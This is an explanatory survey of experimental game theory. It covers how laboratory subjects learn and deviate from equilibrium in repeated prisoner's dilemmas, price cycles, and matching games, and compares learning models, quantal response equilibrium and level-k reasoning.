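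This pattern is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A correlated equilibrium assigns probabilities to combinations of actions so that no player, knowing their own action and what it implies about the other's, would gain by changing it. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently. In this pattern, when the first player chooses Top, the second is equally likely to choose Centre or Right, so Top earns 150 on average, while Middle would earn 50 and Bottom 100.

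Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that players can reach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator or communication. In their model, each player looks back at every round in which they used their current action and calculates how much more another action would have earned. They switch to that action with a probability proportional to this difference, called regret. If everyone does this, the frequencies of the combinations of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria, even if play never settles.

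In the experiment, pairs played the game many times, and in most treatments they did not know each other's payoffs. Average play was close to the correlated equilibrium that pays 150, not to the Nash equilibrium. Players responded strongly when another action would have earned them more.

The same idea applies to Engle-Warnick and Hopkins's games. In their stable game, the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium. Their unstable game has many correlated equilibria, one of which has the same frequencies as the cycle in which the players never match. Their subjects' habit of responding to the last move could therefore be consistent with correlated equilibrium in the unstable game, but not in the stable one.

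### Cycles in prices

Many economists became interested in these games because of their implications for prices. In a widely used model by Hal Varian, shops charge different prices for the same good because the only equilibrium is mixed, and each shop draws its price at random. The best responses form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The best response to a high price is a medium one, the best response to a medium price is a low one, and when prices are low enough it pays to raise them again. Francis Edgeworth described such cycles long before game theory existed. According to Cason and colleagues, several market experiments between 1994 and 2005 found both persistent price cycles and average price frequencies close to the Nash equilibrium.

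In *Eigenmanifold in Game* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues reanalysed two more recent experiments in which players could choose any price or position within a range. They divided the range into 10 to 100 intervals and treated each as an action. They used the replicator equation near the Nash equilibrium to predict the direction and strength of rotation between every pair of intervals, and compared the predictions with the data.

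The match was statistically significant for all six game versions and at every level of detail. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because 100 intervals give 4,950 pairs, all calculated from the same few thousand observations. A change of direction between two versions of the position game is more convincing. In one version, players moved down the range in small steps and occasionally jumped back up, while in the other they did the reverse. The equation predicted both patterns from the payoffs.

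The same group reports similar matches in 17 experimental settings with a fixed list of actions, including O'Neill's card game.

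## What changes when the same players meet every round?

Most learning models assume that players ignore their own influence on others. But someone who meets the same partner every round may gain by giving up money now to change what the partner does later. Fixed partners can gain by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and some players in Friedman's groups of two and four did so. They have nothing to gain by cooperating in constant-sum games.

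### The series as one game

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned R points, where R was 32, 40 or 48. If both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, a computer had the same pair play again with a fixed probability c.

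Defecting is dominant in the stage game. Over the whole series, however, players can use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting in every round after that. If both use it, a player who defects gains 50 − R at once but loses R − 25 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is c/(1 − c), so cooperation is an equilibrium if

50 − R ≤ (R − 25) × c/(1 − c), which simplifies to c ≥ (50 − R)/25.

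When mutual cooperation earns each player R = 32 points a round, cooperation can hold only if c, the chance of another round, is at least 0.72. With c = 0.75, a player can expect three more rounds, so defecting gains 18 points now but loses 21 later. With c = 0.5, a player can expect only one more round, so defecting loses only 7 points later and cooperation breaks down.

Always defecting remains an equilibrium whatever c is, and there are many others between these extremes. A result called the folk theorem shows that two players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs in equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. The pair must be one they can achieve together, and each player must get more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to, which is 25 here.

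Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that when the same players meet every round, equilibrium theory rules out almost nothing an observer might see over a finite number of rounds. The theory therefore gives little idea of what the players will do, and data from their games can hardly refute Nash equilibrium.

### Players who teach

Simple learning rules have the opposite problem of making a definite prediction that is often wrong. Under fictitious play, a player defects from the first round, since defecting is the best response to any belief about the partner's next move. A reinforcement learner can start cooperating by chance, but the usual rule credits an action only with the payoff from the same round. If defecting earns 50 in one round but lowers payoffs in the next five, the rule still reinforces it. Shachat and Swarthout (2008),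 in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, note that the standard learning models do poorly in games where players can benefit from cooperating outside the stage-game equilibrium.

Someone who understands how a partner learns can also exploit it. Suppose that in the earlier Hawk-Dove game, the opponent uses fictitious play and has seen the player choose Hawk in five of ten rounds. The opponent chooses Hawk, so the player's best response is Dove, which earns 0. But if the player chooses Hawk six more times, losing 2 points each time, Hawk's share rises to 11 of 16 rounds. This is more than two-thirds, so the opponent switches to Dove, and the player earns 8 in each later round by continuing to choose Hawk. A player who always gave the best response to the opponent's last move would have kept choosing Dove and earned nothing.

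People can exploit learners in this way. In a 1967 experiment that Shachat and Swarthout describe, David Messick had people play a constant-sum game against a computer that used fictitious play. The participants earned substantially more than a minimax strategy guarantees, and even more when the computer's play was based on only the last five rounds.

In 2002, Camerer, Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong added this kind of behaviour, which they called strategic teaching, to the EWA model. In their version, some players learn by EWA, while sophisticated players predict how the learners will respond and choose the plan with the highest total payoff over the remaining rounds. The main extra parameters are the share of sophisticated players, what those players believe that share to be, and how much weight they give to future payoffs. If nobody is sophisticated, the model is ordinary EWA.

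They tested it on trust games that Camerer and Keith Weigelt had run in the 1980s. One borrower faced a series of eight lenders, one per round, and each lender could see what the borrower had done before. A borrower earned 60 by repaying a loan, 150 by defaulting and 10 if the lender refused to lend. If a default ends all further lending, a borrower who defaults in the first round earns 150 + 7 × 10 = 220, while one who repays seven loans and then defaults earns 7 × 60 + 150 = 570. Borrowers did mostly repay early in a series and default more often near the end.

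The standard explanation in game theory is reputation. A few borrowers had different payoffs that made repaying the better choice, and the other borrowers repaid so that lenders would think they might be among those few. In the teaching model, lenders become more willing to lend after seeing loans repaid, and need not reason about the borrower's type. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that the teaching model predicted play better than a version of the reputation equilibrium with quantal response errors. Both explanations predict the same broad pattern, so the test depends on how closely each matches the details.

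### When players know which round is last

If everyone knows when a series will end, backward reasoning implies that players will defect in every round, however long the series is. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nothing a player does in the second-last round can affect the last. Players therefore have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

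In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) gave 35 students in Bielefeld many chances to discover this. Each student played 25 series of ten rounds, with a new partner for each series. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs per round, and mutual defection paid 10. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 145, and the cooperator lost 50.

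The students first learned to cooperate. In the third series, only 4 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then defected to the end once either player had defected. In the last five series, 96 per cent of pairs did so. The students began to defect earlier only after they had learned to cooperate. The average round in which they intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in the 13th series to 7.4 in the 25th, and it fell in all six groups of students. At that rate, the average would have taken more than 40 further series to reach the first round.

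So experience first moved play away from backward reasoning and later toward it. A simple taste for cooperation does not easily explain this, because most students defected once the end was near. The reputation theory that David Kreps and colleagues published in 1982 predicts cooperation followed by defection, but it predicts this pattern from the first series, before anyone has learned anything.

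Selten and Stoecker proposed a simple learning rule instead. Players whose partner defected first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier next time. Players who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, since they might have gained by waiting. Of the 585 cases in which they could check whether a player's plan had changed, only 21 went in a direction the rule excludes. When they estimated each student's tendencies from the first 20 series, the rule predicted which students would shift most in the last five, significantly so in three of the five groups they tested.

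In simulations with a very large population, tiny differences in these tendencies could greatly change the outcome. In one example, players who defected first had a 40 per cent chance of waiting longer next time, and those who defected at the same time as their partner had a 10 per cent chance of defecting earlier. When players whose partner defected first had a 26.4 per cent chance of defecting earlier, nearly everyone ended up planning to defect in one of the last three rounds, but at 26.5 per cent, nearly everyone planned to defect in one of the first three. In a small group, the rule implies that cooperation will eventually disappear, because nobody ever plans to wait longer than the most patient member. But Selten and Stoecker warned that this could take a very long time, and that small errors in the model might change the result.

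Later experiments seemed to contradict theirs. In James Andreoni and John Miller's 1993 experiment, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first series to 5.5 in the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one to find out why.

They found that people take time to learn threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so many of them defect early. As they learn to use thresholds, early defections become rarer and the first defection comes later on average. Meanwhile, players who already use thresholds choose earlier rounds. An experiment can show either trend, depending on which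 process is faster and when the experimenters stop. In the new experiment's eight-round game with favourable payoffs, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier every ten series.

The new experiment also tested a common explanation, that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues used an easy game and a difficult one, each with four or eight rounds. In both games, each player earned 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 63 and the other player 22 in the easy game, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult game.

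To measure how attractive cooperation is, suppose that a partner either uses grim trigger or always defects. In the easy eight-round game, grim trigger earns 8 × 51 = 408 against a partner who uses grim trigger, which is 72 more than the 63 + 7 × 39 = 336 from always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 17 less than always defecting. Grim trigger therefore earns more on average if the chance that the partner uses it is above 17/(17 + 72), or 19 per cent.

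| Game | Required chance of a grim partner | First-round cooperation, series 1–15 | First-round cooperation, series 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |

The two games in the middle have the same required chance, but one needs twice as many steps of backward reasoning. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from it, not because the reasoning is harder.

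Thirty series were too few to show where play would end, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a belief-learning model for each student and simulated much longer sessions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent after a great deal of experience, though it was still declining slowly after 1,000 series. When they put the same simulated players into the difficult eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 series, which suggests that the payoffs sustained cooperation in the easy game, rather than the way these people learned. The simulations don't establish whether cooperation would eventually disappear, and no laboratory session could run long enough to find out.

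### When the game might always continue

Players cannot reason backward from the last round if they don't know which round will be last. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games whose known length equaled the random games' average. People cooperated more when the end was random, as theory predicts.

Even when a game can support cooperation in equilibrium, players may not cooperate, because a new partner may intend to defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also asked when cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning that grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to play either. With their payoffs, this requires c ≥ 1 − (R − 25)/38, where c is the probability of another round and R is the payoff to each player when both cooperate.

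| Points each for mutual cooperation (R) | Lowest c for cooperation to be an equilibrium | Lowest c for it to be risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

They tested each payoff with c at 0.5 and at 0.75. The 266 students played between 23 and 77 series each, with a new partner each time, so the students had much more opportunity to learn than participants in most earlier experiments.

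In their first series, students did not always cooperate more when the game was more likely to continue, but with experience they did. Cooperation fell to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium (R = 32 and c = 0.5), and often stayed low where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. In the three treatments where it was both an equilibrium and risk-dominant, cooperation rose on average but fell in several sessions. Students reached high levels of cooperation only when the payoff from cooperation and the chance of continuing were high enough.

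*Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Engle-Warnick, 2007) includes another example, a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 90, mutual defection 60, and a lone defector 180 while the other player got nothing. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of continuing is at least 0.75, and Engle-Warnick set it at 0.8. Students still defected more as they gained experience. The calculation used for Dal Bó and Fréchette's game gives a risk-dominance threshold of 0.83 here, so at 0.8 cooperation was too risky against an unknown partner.

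*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a later survey, combined data from many experiments and likewise found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this does not guarantee cooperation. These results undermine the common assumption in applied economics that people will reach the most cooperative equilibrium available. They also support equilibrium theory in one respect, because experienced players did not sustain cooperation where the theory rules it out.

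### Predicting how much people will cooperate

If experience determines whether cooperation grows, a learning model should predict it. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, tested this on 161 laboratory sessions in which 2,612 participants played prisoner's dilemmas that ended after a random number of rounds. On average, people cooperated 10.5 per cent of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 53.6 per cent where it was risk-dominant.

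In their model, players learn only whether to cooperate in the first round of a series. The probability that they do is

1 / (1 + exp[−(−0.27 + 1.29d + e)]),

where d is how far the chance of continuing exceeds the risk-dominance threshold, and e represents experience. It starts at zero. After each series, players add 0.18 times their total payoff to e if they cooperated in the first round, and subtract it if they defected. The payoffs are rescaled so that each round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and each round of mutual defection 0. After the first round, players almost always continue to cooperate if both have just done so, and almost never cooperate if both have just defected. If only one cooperated, each cooperates next time with a probability of about 0.36.

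For example, when d is zero, a beginner cooperates with probability 0.43. Five rounds of mutual cooperation raise this to 0.66. If the player instead defects against a cooperator, earning 3, and then earns nothing in four rounds of mutual defection, the probability falls to 0.31. It falls because defecting brought a positive payoff, even though cooperating with a willing partner would have brought a larger one.

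The model applies ordinary reinforcement learning to a whole series of rounds instead of a single round. A player's total payoff depends on how the partner reacts, so players can learn that early cooperation raises it without thinking about how they influence their partner. The model does not explain why people respond to their partners as they do after the first round, because the probabilities of those responses are estimated from the data. Strategic teaching might partly explain them.

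Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used a learning model to predict each session's average cooperation from the payoffs and the lengths of the series. They estimated the model's parameters from other sessions and used no choices from the session they were predicting. The model's typical error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for a regression on d alone and 23 for predicting the same average every time. The best machine-learning method was almost exactly as accurate as the learning model. For games with values of d outside the range used for estimation, the typical error was about 13 points for the learning model and about 15 for the best machine-learning method, though this difference was not quite significant.

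Letting players in the model learn in every round did not improve its predictions, and allowing for two types of player improved them only slightly. Models in which players learned to choose among fixed strategies, such as always defecting, predicted significantly worse. If the model is right, people who behave very differently may have started out much alike. Someone who happens to meet several defectors early on can become a habitual defector, even in a game that favours cooperation.

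These predictions apply to games without communication. When players can talk before choosing their strategies, Andres found that a different threshold for the chance that the game continues helped predict cooperation. Where this threshold predicted a different effect of a change in payoffs than the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds did, behaviour was consistent with the new threshold.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also simulated sessions far longer than any experiment. Cooperation stayed low when it was not risk-dominant and became high when the chance of continuing was well above the threshold. In between, 90 per cent of simulated sessions had cooperation rates ranging from 0 to 79 per cent, even after 10,000 series. The rules and payoffs were the same in all of them, so the differences came from chance in whom the players met and what they tried.

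## How did behavioural game theory come to favour dynamic accounts?

Many of the economists who began studying learning around 1990 wanted a better justification for Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had grown unhappy with the assumption that players reason their way to it. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* singles out a 1988 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps on how people of limited rationality might instead reach equilibrium by learning. The paper was never published, but it was very influential.

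In the mid-1990s, Mailath used evolutionary theory to argue that equilibrium does not require clever players. Weibull told a meeting of econometricians in 1997 that the evolutionary and standard approaches were complementary, and that they made the same predictions in some games and different ones in others.

*The Theory of Learning in Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1998) gave the fullest statement of this position. It explained equilibrium as the eventual result of people with limited rationality repeatedly trying to improve their choices, and offered its models both as a foundation for equilibrium theory and as a way to evaluate and modify it. Daniel Friedman, who had been testing evolutionary models in the laboratory for years, reviewed the book in *Evolutionary economics goes mainstream* (1998), describing it as a mainstream survey of a key branch of evolutionary economics.

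Economists still expected play to reach equilibrium, but they now accepted that people get there by adjusting, so they had to ask how long the adjustment takes and whether it always ends. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, describe equilibrium as the end of the story of how people think, optimise and learn. Most laboratory sessions last between ten and a few hundred rounds, and the experiments on ultimatum offers and repeated prisoner's dilemmas suggest that players are often still adjusting when the session ends.

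### From biology to psychology

The models of adjustment also changed. Experimenters had records of what each person saw, chose and earned, and they increasingly used these to estimate rules for individuals rather than describe whole populations with an equation borrowed from biology.

In *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (1997) argued that equilibrium theorists assumed more rationality than people have, while evolutionary theorists used very simple models, mostly developed for animals, whose players might not realise they were in a game. Camerer wanted a middle course between "over-rational equilibrium analyses and under-rational adaptive analyses". The method was to find a game in which standard theory makes a bold prediction, look for plausible explanations if people behave differently, and then build those explanations into the formal theory.

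One of Camerer's examples shows that a rule based only on payoffs can miss the effect of the order of moves. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players each chose A or B. If both chose the same action, they earned nothing. Otherwise the one who chose B earned 6 and the other earned 2. When they moved simultaneously, row players chose B 62 per cent of the time and column players 65 per cent, roughly as in the mixed equilibrium, where both choose it 75 per cent of the time. In another version the row player moved first, but the column player couldn't see the move. Row players then chose B 88 per cent of the time and column players only 30 per cent.

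Both versions had the same payoffs, and the column player knew the same thing about the row player's choice in each. Camerer suggested that people think harder about someone's motives when they know that person has already moved. If so, a model of strategic behaviour would have to include how people think about a game as well as how they respond to its results.

Theorists and experimenters did not make this second change together. *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 survey, accepts that learning models should be reasonable approximations of real play, but says little about attempts to estimate the rules subjects use. Many theorists wanted to know where broad classes of rules lead, while Camerer and colleagues wanted one rule, with as few parameters as possible, that would predict the path of play in many games.

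### How much do the mistakes cost?

Supporters of equilibrium could answer that players lost little money by departing from it. Glenn Harrison made this argument in 1989 about first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Subjects usually bid more than they would in an equilibrium of risk-neutral players, but Harrison pointed out that this reduced their expected income very little.

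Small departures from equilibrium can cost players very little. Suppose two people bid for a prize, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. Each values the prize at a random amount between $0 and $10, with all amounts equally likely. At equilibrium, both bid half their value. Someone who values the prize at $6 bids $3, wins 60 per cent of the time and earns $1.80 on average. If they bid $3.60 instead, they win 72 per cent of the time and earn $1.73, so bidding 20 per cent too much costs them about seven cents. The loss here grows with the square of the mistake, so bidding 10 per cent too much costs less than two cents.

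Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, calculated such losses for three experiments. They assumed that players learn how their opponents behave, but only from what they observe. For example, a proposer in the ultimatum game who never makes low offers may keep overestimating how often responders would refuse them. Average losses were 3 to 64 cents per player, in games with stakes of $2 to $30.

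The players' small losses are good evidence that they were not being foolish, but weaker evidence that equilibrium predicts what they do. If each mistake loses a player little money, many different patterns of play lead to only small losses. Fudenberg and Levine found that small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the three experiments.

The randomly drawn game that Erev and colleagues' subjects played for 500 rounds has the same problem, because neither player had much reason to change. Choosing A too often cost player 2 only about 0.2 cents a round, or $1.11 in all. Player 1 chose A more than twice as often as in equilibrium, but player 1's mistakes cost only about half as much as player 2's.

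Small losses also don't explain why people tend to err in one direction. Harrison's bidders tended to bid too much, though they could have lost the same seven cents by bidding too little.

### Equilibrium with errors

In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players make mistakes that lose them little more often than mistakes that lose them a lot. QRE turns the small-loss argument into a prediction, because each player's mistakes change what is best for the others. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace its treatment of errors to models of random choice from mathematical psychology and statistics. QRE is a static theory, since it does not need to explain how players came to expect one another's mistakes.

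Its great success is with games like the ones Ochs used. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to Ochs's data, among others, in the paper that introduced it. In the version where Up can pay the row player 9, let p be the probability of Up and r the probability of Right. Up's advantage over Down is 9 − 10r, and Right's advantage over Left is 2p − 1. With the logit rule,

log[p/(1 − p)] = λ(9 − 10r) and log[r/(1 − r)] = λ(2p − 1).

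Suppose that the row player chose Up half the time or less. Right would then have no advantage, so the column player would choose it no more than half the time. But in that case Up would earn at least 4 more than Down, and the row player would choose Up more than half the time, which contradicts the starting assumption. So whenever players respond to payoffs at all, and still make errors, Up must be more common than the 50 per cent that Nash equilibrium predicts. Solving the two equations gives these frequencies:

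| Precision, λ | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 61% | 90% |
| no errors (Nash) | 50% | 90% |

The direction of the error no longer depends on choosing a suitable λ, but how far play moves still does, and researchers usually estimate λ from the data. If λ is higher in later rounds, errors have become rarer with experience, so QRE can describe some of the results of learning without describing how people learn.

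In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt collected a set of games in which people played close to Nash equilibrium until a change in payoffs moved them far from it. In theory, the change should have had either no effect or a different one. One of the games was a form of matching pennies that people played only once. The row player earned 80 or 40, except when the outcome was Top and Left, where the prize varied. The column player's payoffs stayed the same.

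| Row player's prize for Top and Left | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players followed their own payoffs, and column players seem to have expected it.

In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents, and both receive the lower claim. The person who claimed less also receives a bonus, which comes out of the other's payment. Each would like to claim slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 180, about 80 per cent of subjects claimed 180. With a bonus of 5, about the same proportion claimed 300.

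Nash equilibrium predicts no difference between the two, while in a QRE the size of the bonus matters because it determines how much a high claim can cost. The result is also hard to explain if departures from equilibrium come mainly from slow learning, because the subjects responded strongly to the bonus without any earlier rounds to learn from. When Monica Capra, Goeree and colleagues had people play a similar game for ten rounds, claims stayed near the top of the range with the smallest bonus and fell towards the equilibrium at the bottom only when the bonus was large.

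Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that QRE can match any pattern of choices in a single game if the distribution of errors is unrestricted. Its supporters therefore fix the form of the errors in advance, as the logit rule does, and test whether QRE predicts how play changes from one game to another. Goeree and Holt's results are evidence of that kind. But QRE still describes a steady state, so it cannot explain why the choices of groups playing rock-paper-scissors cycled in one direction with one set of payoffs and in the opposite direction with another.

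### Twelve games and five static theories

In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published the largest comparison of static theories. In their experiment, 108 groups of eight students in Bonn each played one of twelve games similar to matching pennies for 200 rounds. Six of the games were constant-sum, and the other six had the same Nash equilibria but were not constant-sum. Later analysis found cycles in the data.

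Besides Nash equilibrium and QRE, they tested three concepts that describe the steady state of a simple habit:

- In an action-sampling equilibrium, players recall a fixed number of their opponents' past choices and give the best response to that sample.
- In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1998, players recall equally many results from each of their own actions and choose whichever earned more.
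- In an impulse-balance equilibrium, players who see that the other action would have paid more feel an impulse towards it, in proportion to what they missed. At equilibrium the impulses in the two directions are equal on average.

One of the games shows how impulse balance works. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 8, 6 | 0, 14 |
| Down | 7, 7 | 10, 4 |

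The row player can guarantee 7 by choosing Down. The theory treats anything below this amount as a loss and makes losses count double, which it does by halving whatever lies above 7. So 8 becomes 7.5 and 10 becomes 8.5. Against Left, Up is now better by 0.5; against Right, Down is better by 8.5. Let u be the probability of Up and l the probability of Left. A row player feels an impulse towards Up after choosing Down against Left, and towards Down after choosing Up against Right, so the two balance when

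0.5(1 − u)l = 8.5u(1 − l).

The column player can guarantee 6, and the same steps give 4ul = 2.5(1 − u)(1 − l). In the solution, the row player chooses Up 16.1 per cent of the time and the column player chooses Left 76.5 per cent of the time. The students chose Up 16.3 per cent of the time and Left 79.3 per cent. Nash equilibrium predicts 27.3 per cent for Up and 90.9 per cent for Left.

Not every game came out so neatly. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, list the predictions and results for all twelve, of which these are four:

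| Percentage choosing Left, then Up | Observed | Nash | Action sampling | Impulse balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 69.0, 7.9 | 90.9, 9.1 | 70.5, 9.0 | 58.0, 6.8 |
| Game 3 | 79.3, 16.3 | 90.9, 27.3 | 77.4, 20.8 | 76.5, 16.1 |
| Game 6 | 59.6, 44.5 | 63.6, 45.5 | 59.6, 42.6 | 60.0, 40.0 |
| Game 7 | 56.4, 14.1 | 90.9, 9.1 | 70.5, 9.0 | 63.4, 10.4 |

Nash equilibrium predicted Left more often than the students chose it in all twelve games. Its predictions were typically off by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for both action sampling and impulse balance. Games 1 and 7 have the same best responses, so Nash equilibrium and action sampling each make the same prediction for both games, but the students chose Left much less often in game 7. Impulse balance makes different predictions for the two games, but it wrongly predicts more Left in game 7 than in game 1.

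Selten and Chmura originally ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree found errors in the calculations. In their reanalysis, published in 2011, Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, but the other four did about equally well. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree also objected that only impulse balance had loss aversion built in. In data from earlier experiments, the other three outperformed impulse balance once they too included loss aversion. Chmura and colleagues later accepted that impulse balance was no better than QRE, but they still ranked both sampling concepts above QRE.

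The comparison therefore counted against Nash equilibrium but was fairly favourable to other static concepts. They can predict well how often people will choose an action in such a game without simulating learning. The sampling and impulse concepts, however, assume that people look back at past rounds, so each suggests a learning rule that might lead to its steady state.

### From steady states to learning rules

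Chmura and colleagues specified two of these rules and compared them with simple reinforcement learning and self-tuning EWA. Under impulse matching, players add up what each action would have gained them over the other, and choose the two actions in proportion to these sums. If the sums are 30 for Up and 70 for Down, the player chooses Up with probability 0.3. Under action sampling, players respond to a random sample of past choices, which makes this rule a simple relative of fictitious play.

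They tested each rule in two ways. First, they simulated groups of eight artificial players who all used the same rule for 200 rounds, to see whether average play would resemble that of the students. Then they used each rule to predict a real student's next choice from that student's history up to a given round.

In the simulations, impulse matching came closest to the students' averages, followed by action sampling, while reinforcement learning and self-tuning EWA were much less accurate. EWA's error was 18 times that of impulse matching. In game 1, simulated EWA players chose Left half the time and Up half the time, whereas the students chose Left 69 per cent of the time and Up 8 per cent. Yet EWA was the best of the four at predicting a real student's next choice, and impulse matching was second.

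Chmura and colleagues suggest that each simulated EWA player responds to a history distorted by the others' errors and adds errors of its own. This cannot happen when the history comes from real people. A learning model can therefore predict the next round well but predict poorly where a group will end up, and researchers who report only tests of next-round prediction may not notice.

They compared the individual predictions with a demanding benchmark, which predicted each choice from the average frequencies observed in the experiments. Even a perfect static theory could do no better. On a scale where coin-tossing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, self-tuning EWA scored 0.637. It and impulse matching were the only rules that significantly beat the benchmark, so the order of people's choices contains information that averages cannot capture. Students repeated their previous choice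 74 per cent of the time. The gain over the benchmark was modest, though, and much individual behaviour remained unpredictable.

Modelling learning added almost nothing to predictions of average play, because after 200 rounds the simulated impulse-matching players were very close to the impulse-balance equilibrium, which researchers can calculate without a simulation. Static theory is less useful for explaining movement within a session, such as the slow rotation that Xu and colleagues found in these same groups.

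### Thinking before learning

Learning models don't explain how people choose in the first round, because they predict choices from experience and players don't have any yet. Researchers usually start a model from the choices people actually made or assume that every action is equally likely. The starting point matters most in games with several equilibria. In Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio's game with a threshold between 7 and 8, all five groups that began below the threshold went to the equilibrium that paid 60 cents a round, and all five that began above it went to the one that paid $1.12.

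Level-k models assume that people reason in a limited number of steps. A level 0 player chooses at random, a level 1 player plays the best response to level 0, and so on. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, developed the idea in the mid-1990s.

In the version that Camerer and colleagues prefer, which they call a cognitive hierarchy, players who use k steps believe that everyone else uses fewer. The share of people who use k steps is

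f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. This formula, the Poisson distribution, makes high levels rare. Camerer and colleagues justify it by the limits of working memory, since each further step of the form "she thinks that he thinks" is harder to keep in mind.

In one beauty contest, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the winning number is 70 per cent of the average guess. Level 0 players guess 50 on average. Level 1 players expect that average and guess 35. With τ = 1.5, level 2 players believe that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, so they expect an average of 41 and guess about 29. Level 3 players guess about 26. The model predicts a mean guess of 35 across all players, whereas the only Nash equilibrium is 0.

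Camerer reported first guesses from many groups. Students averaged 38 at Wharton, 37 in Germany, 46 in Singapore and 22 at Caltech. Chief executives and company presidents averaged 38, and economists with doctorates averaged 27. Guessing 0 would have been a mistake in all of these groups, because the winning number was well above 0.

The level-k model does not predict how guesses change after the first round. In the Singapore groups, who played ten rounds, the mean fell from 46 to 31, then to 25 and 19, and reached 14 in the last round, when the median was 6. The means in rounds two to four are close to the 32, 22 and 18 that would result if people guessed 70 per cent of the previous round's average. A level-k model of the first round and a learning model of the later rounds can together cover all ten rounds, which neither can do alone.

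Camerer and colleagues also compared the cognitive hierarchy with QRE, using 2,558 choices from three studies in which people played each game once, without feedback. The hierarchy's predictions were typically off by about 16, 12 and 8 percentage points in the three studies, and QRE's by about 18, 16 and 9. Across all the games, the hierarchy accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each strategy, compared with 49 per cent for Nash equilibrium.

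The comparison with QRE slightly favours the hierarchy, which had an extra parameter to fit. In one study, the best estimate of τ was 8.4, far more steps than working memory would plausibly allow. The estimates from the other two studies, 0.8 and 2.2, are easier to believe.

Level-k thinking and QRE may also describe different people. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Iriberri and Kovarik studied first choices in games where two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. Backward reasoning implies ending the game at once, but people usually don't. No single model explained these departures, but level-k thinking and QRE together explained most of them, each for different subjects. Models based on concern for others explained very little.

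### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now tend to assign these theories to different stages of play rather than choose among them. Holt (2026), in *Stochastic game theory*, recommends models of introspection such as level-k for games that people play once, models of learning and evolution for the period of adjustment, and Nash or quantal response equilibrium for stable behaviour afterwards, if play settles. For each stage, Holt compares two versions, one in which players respond exactly and one in which they make errors.

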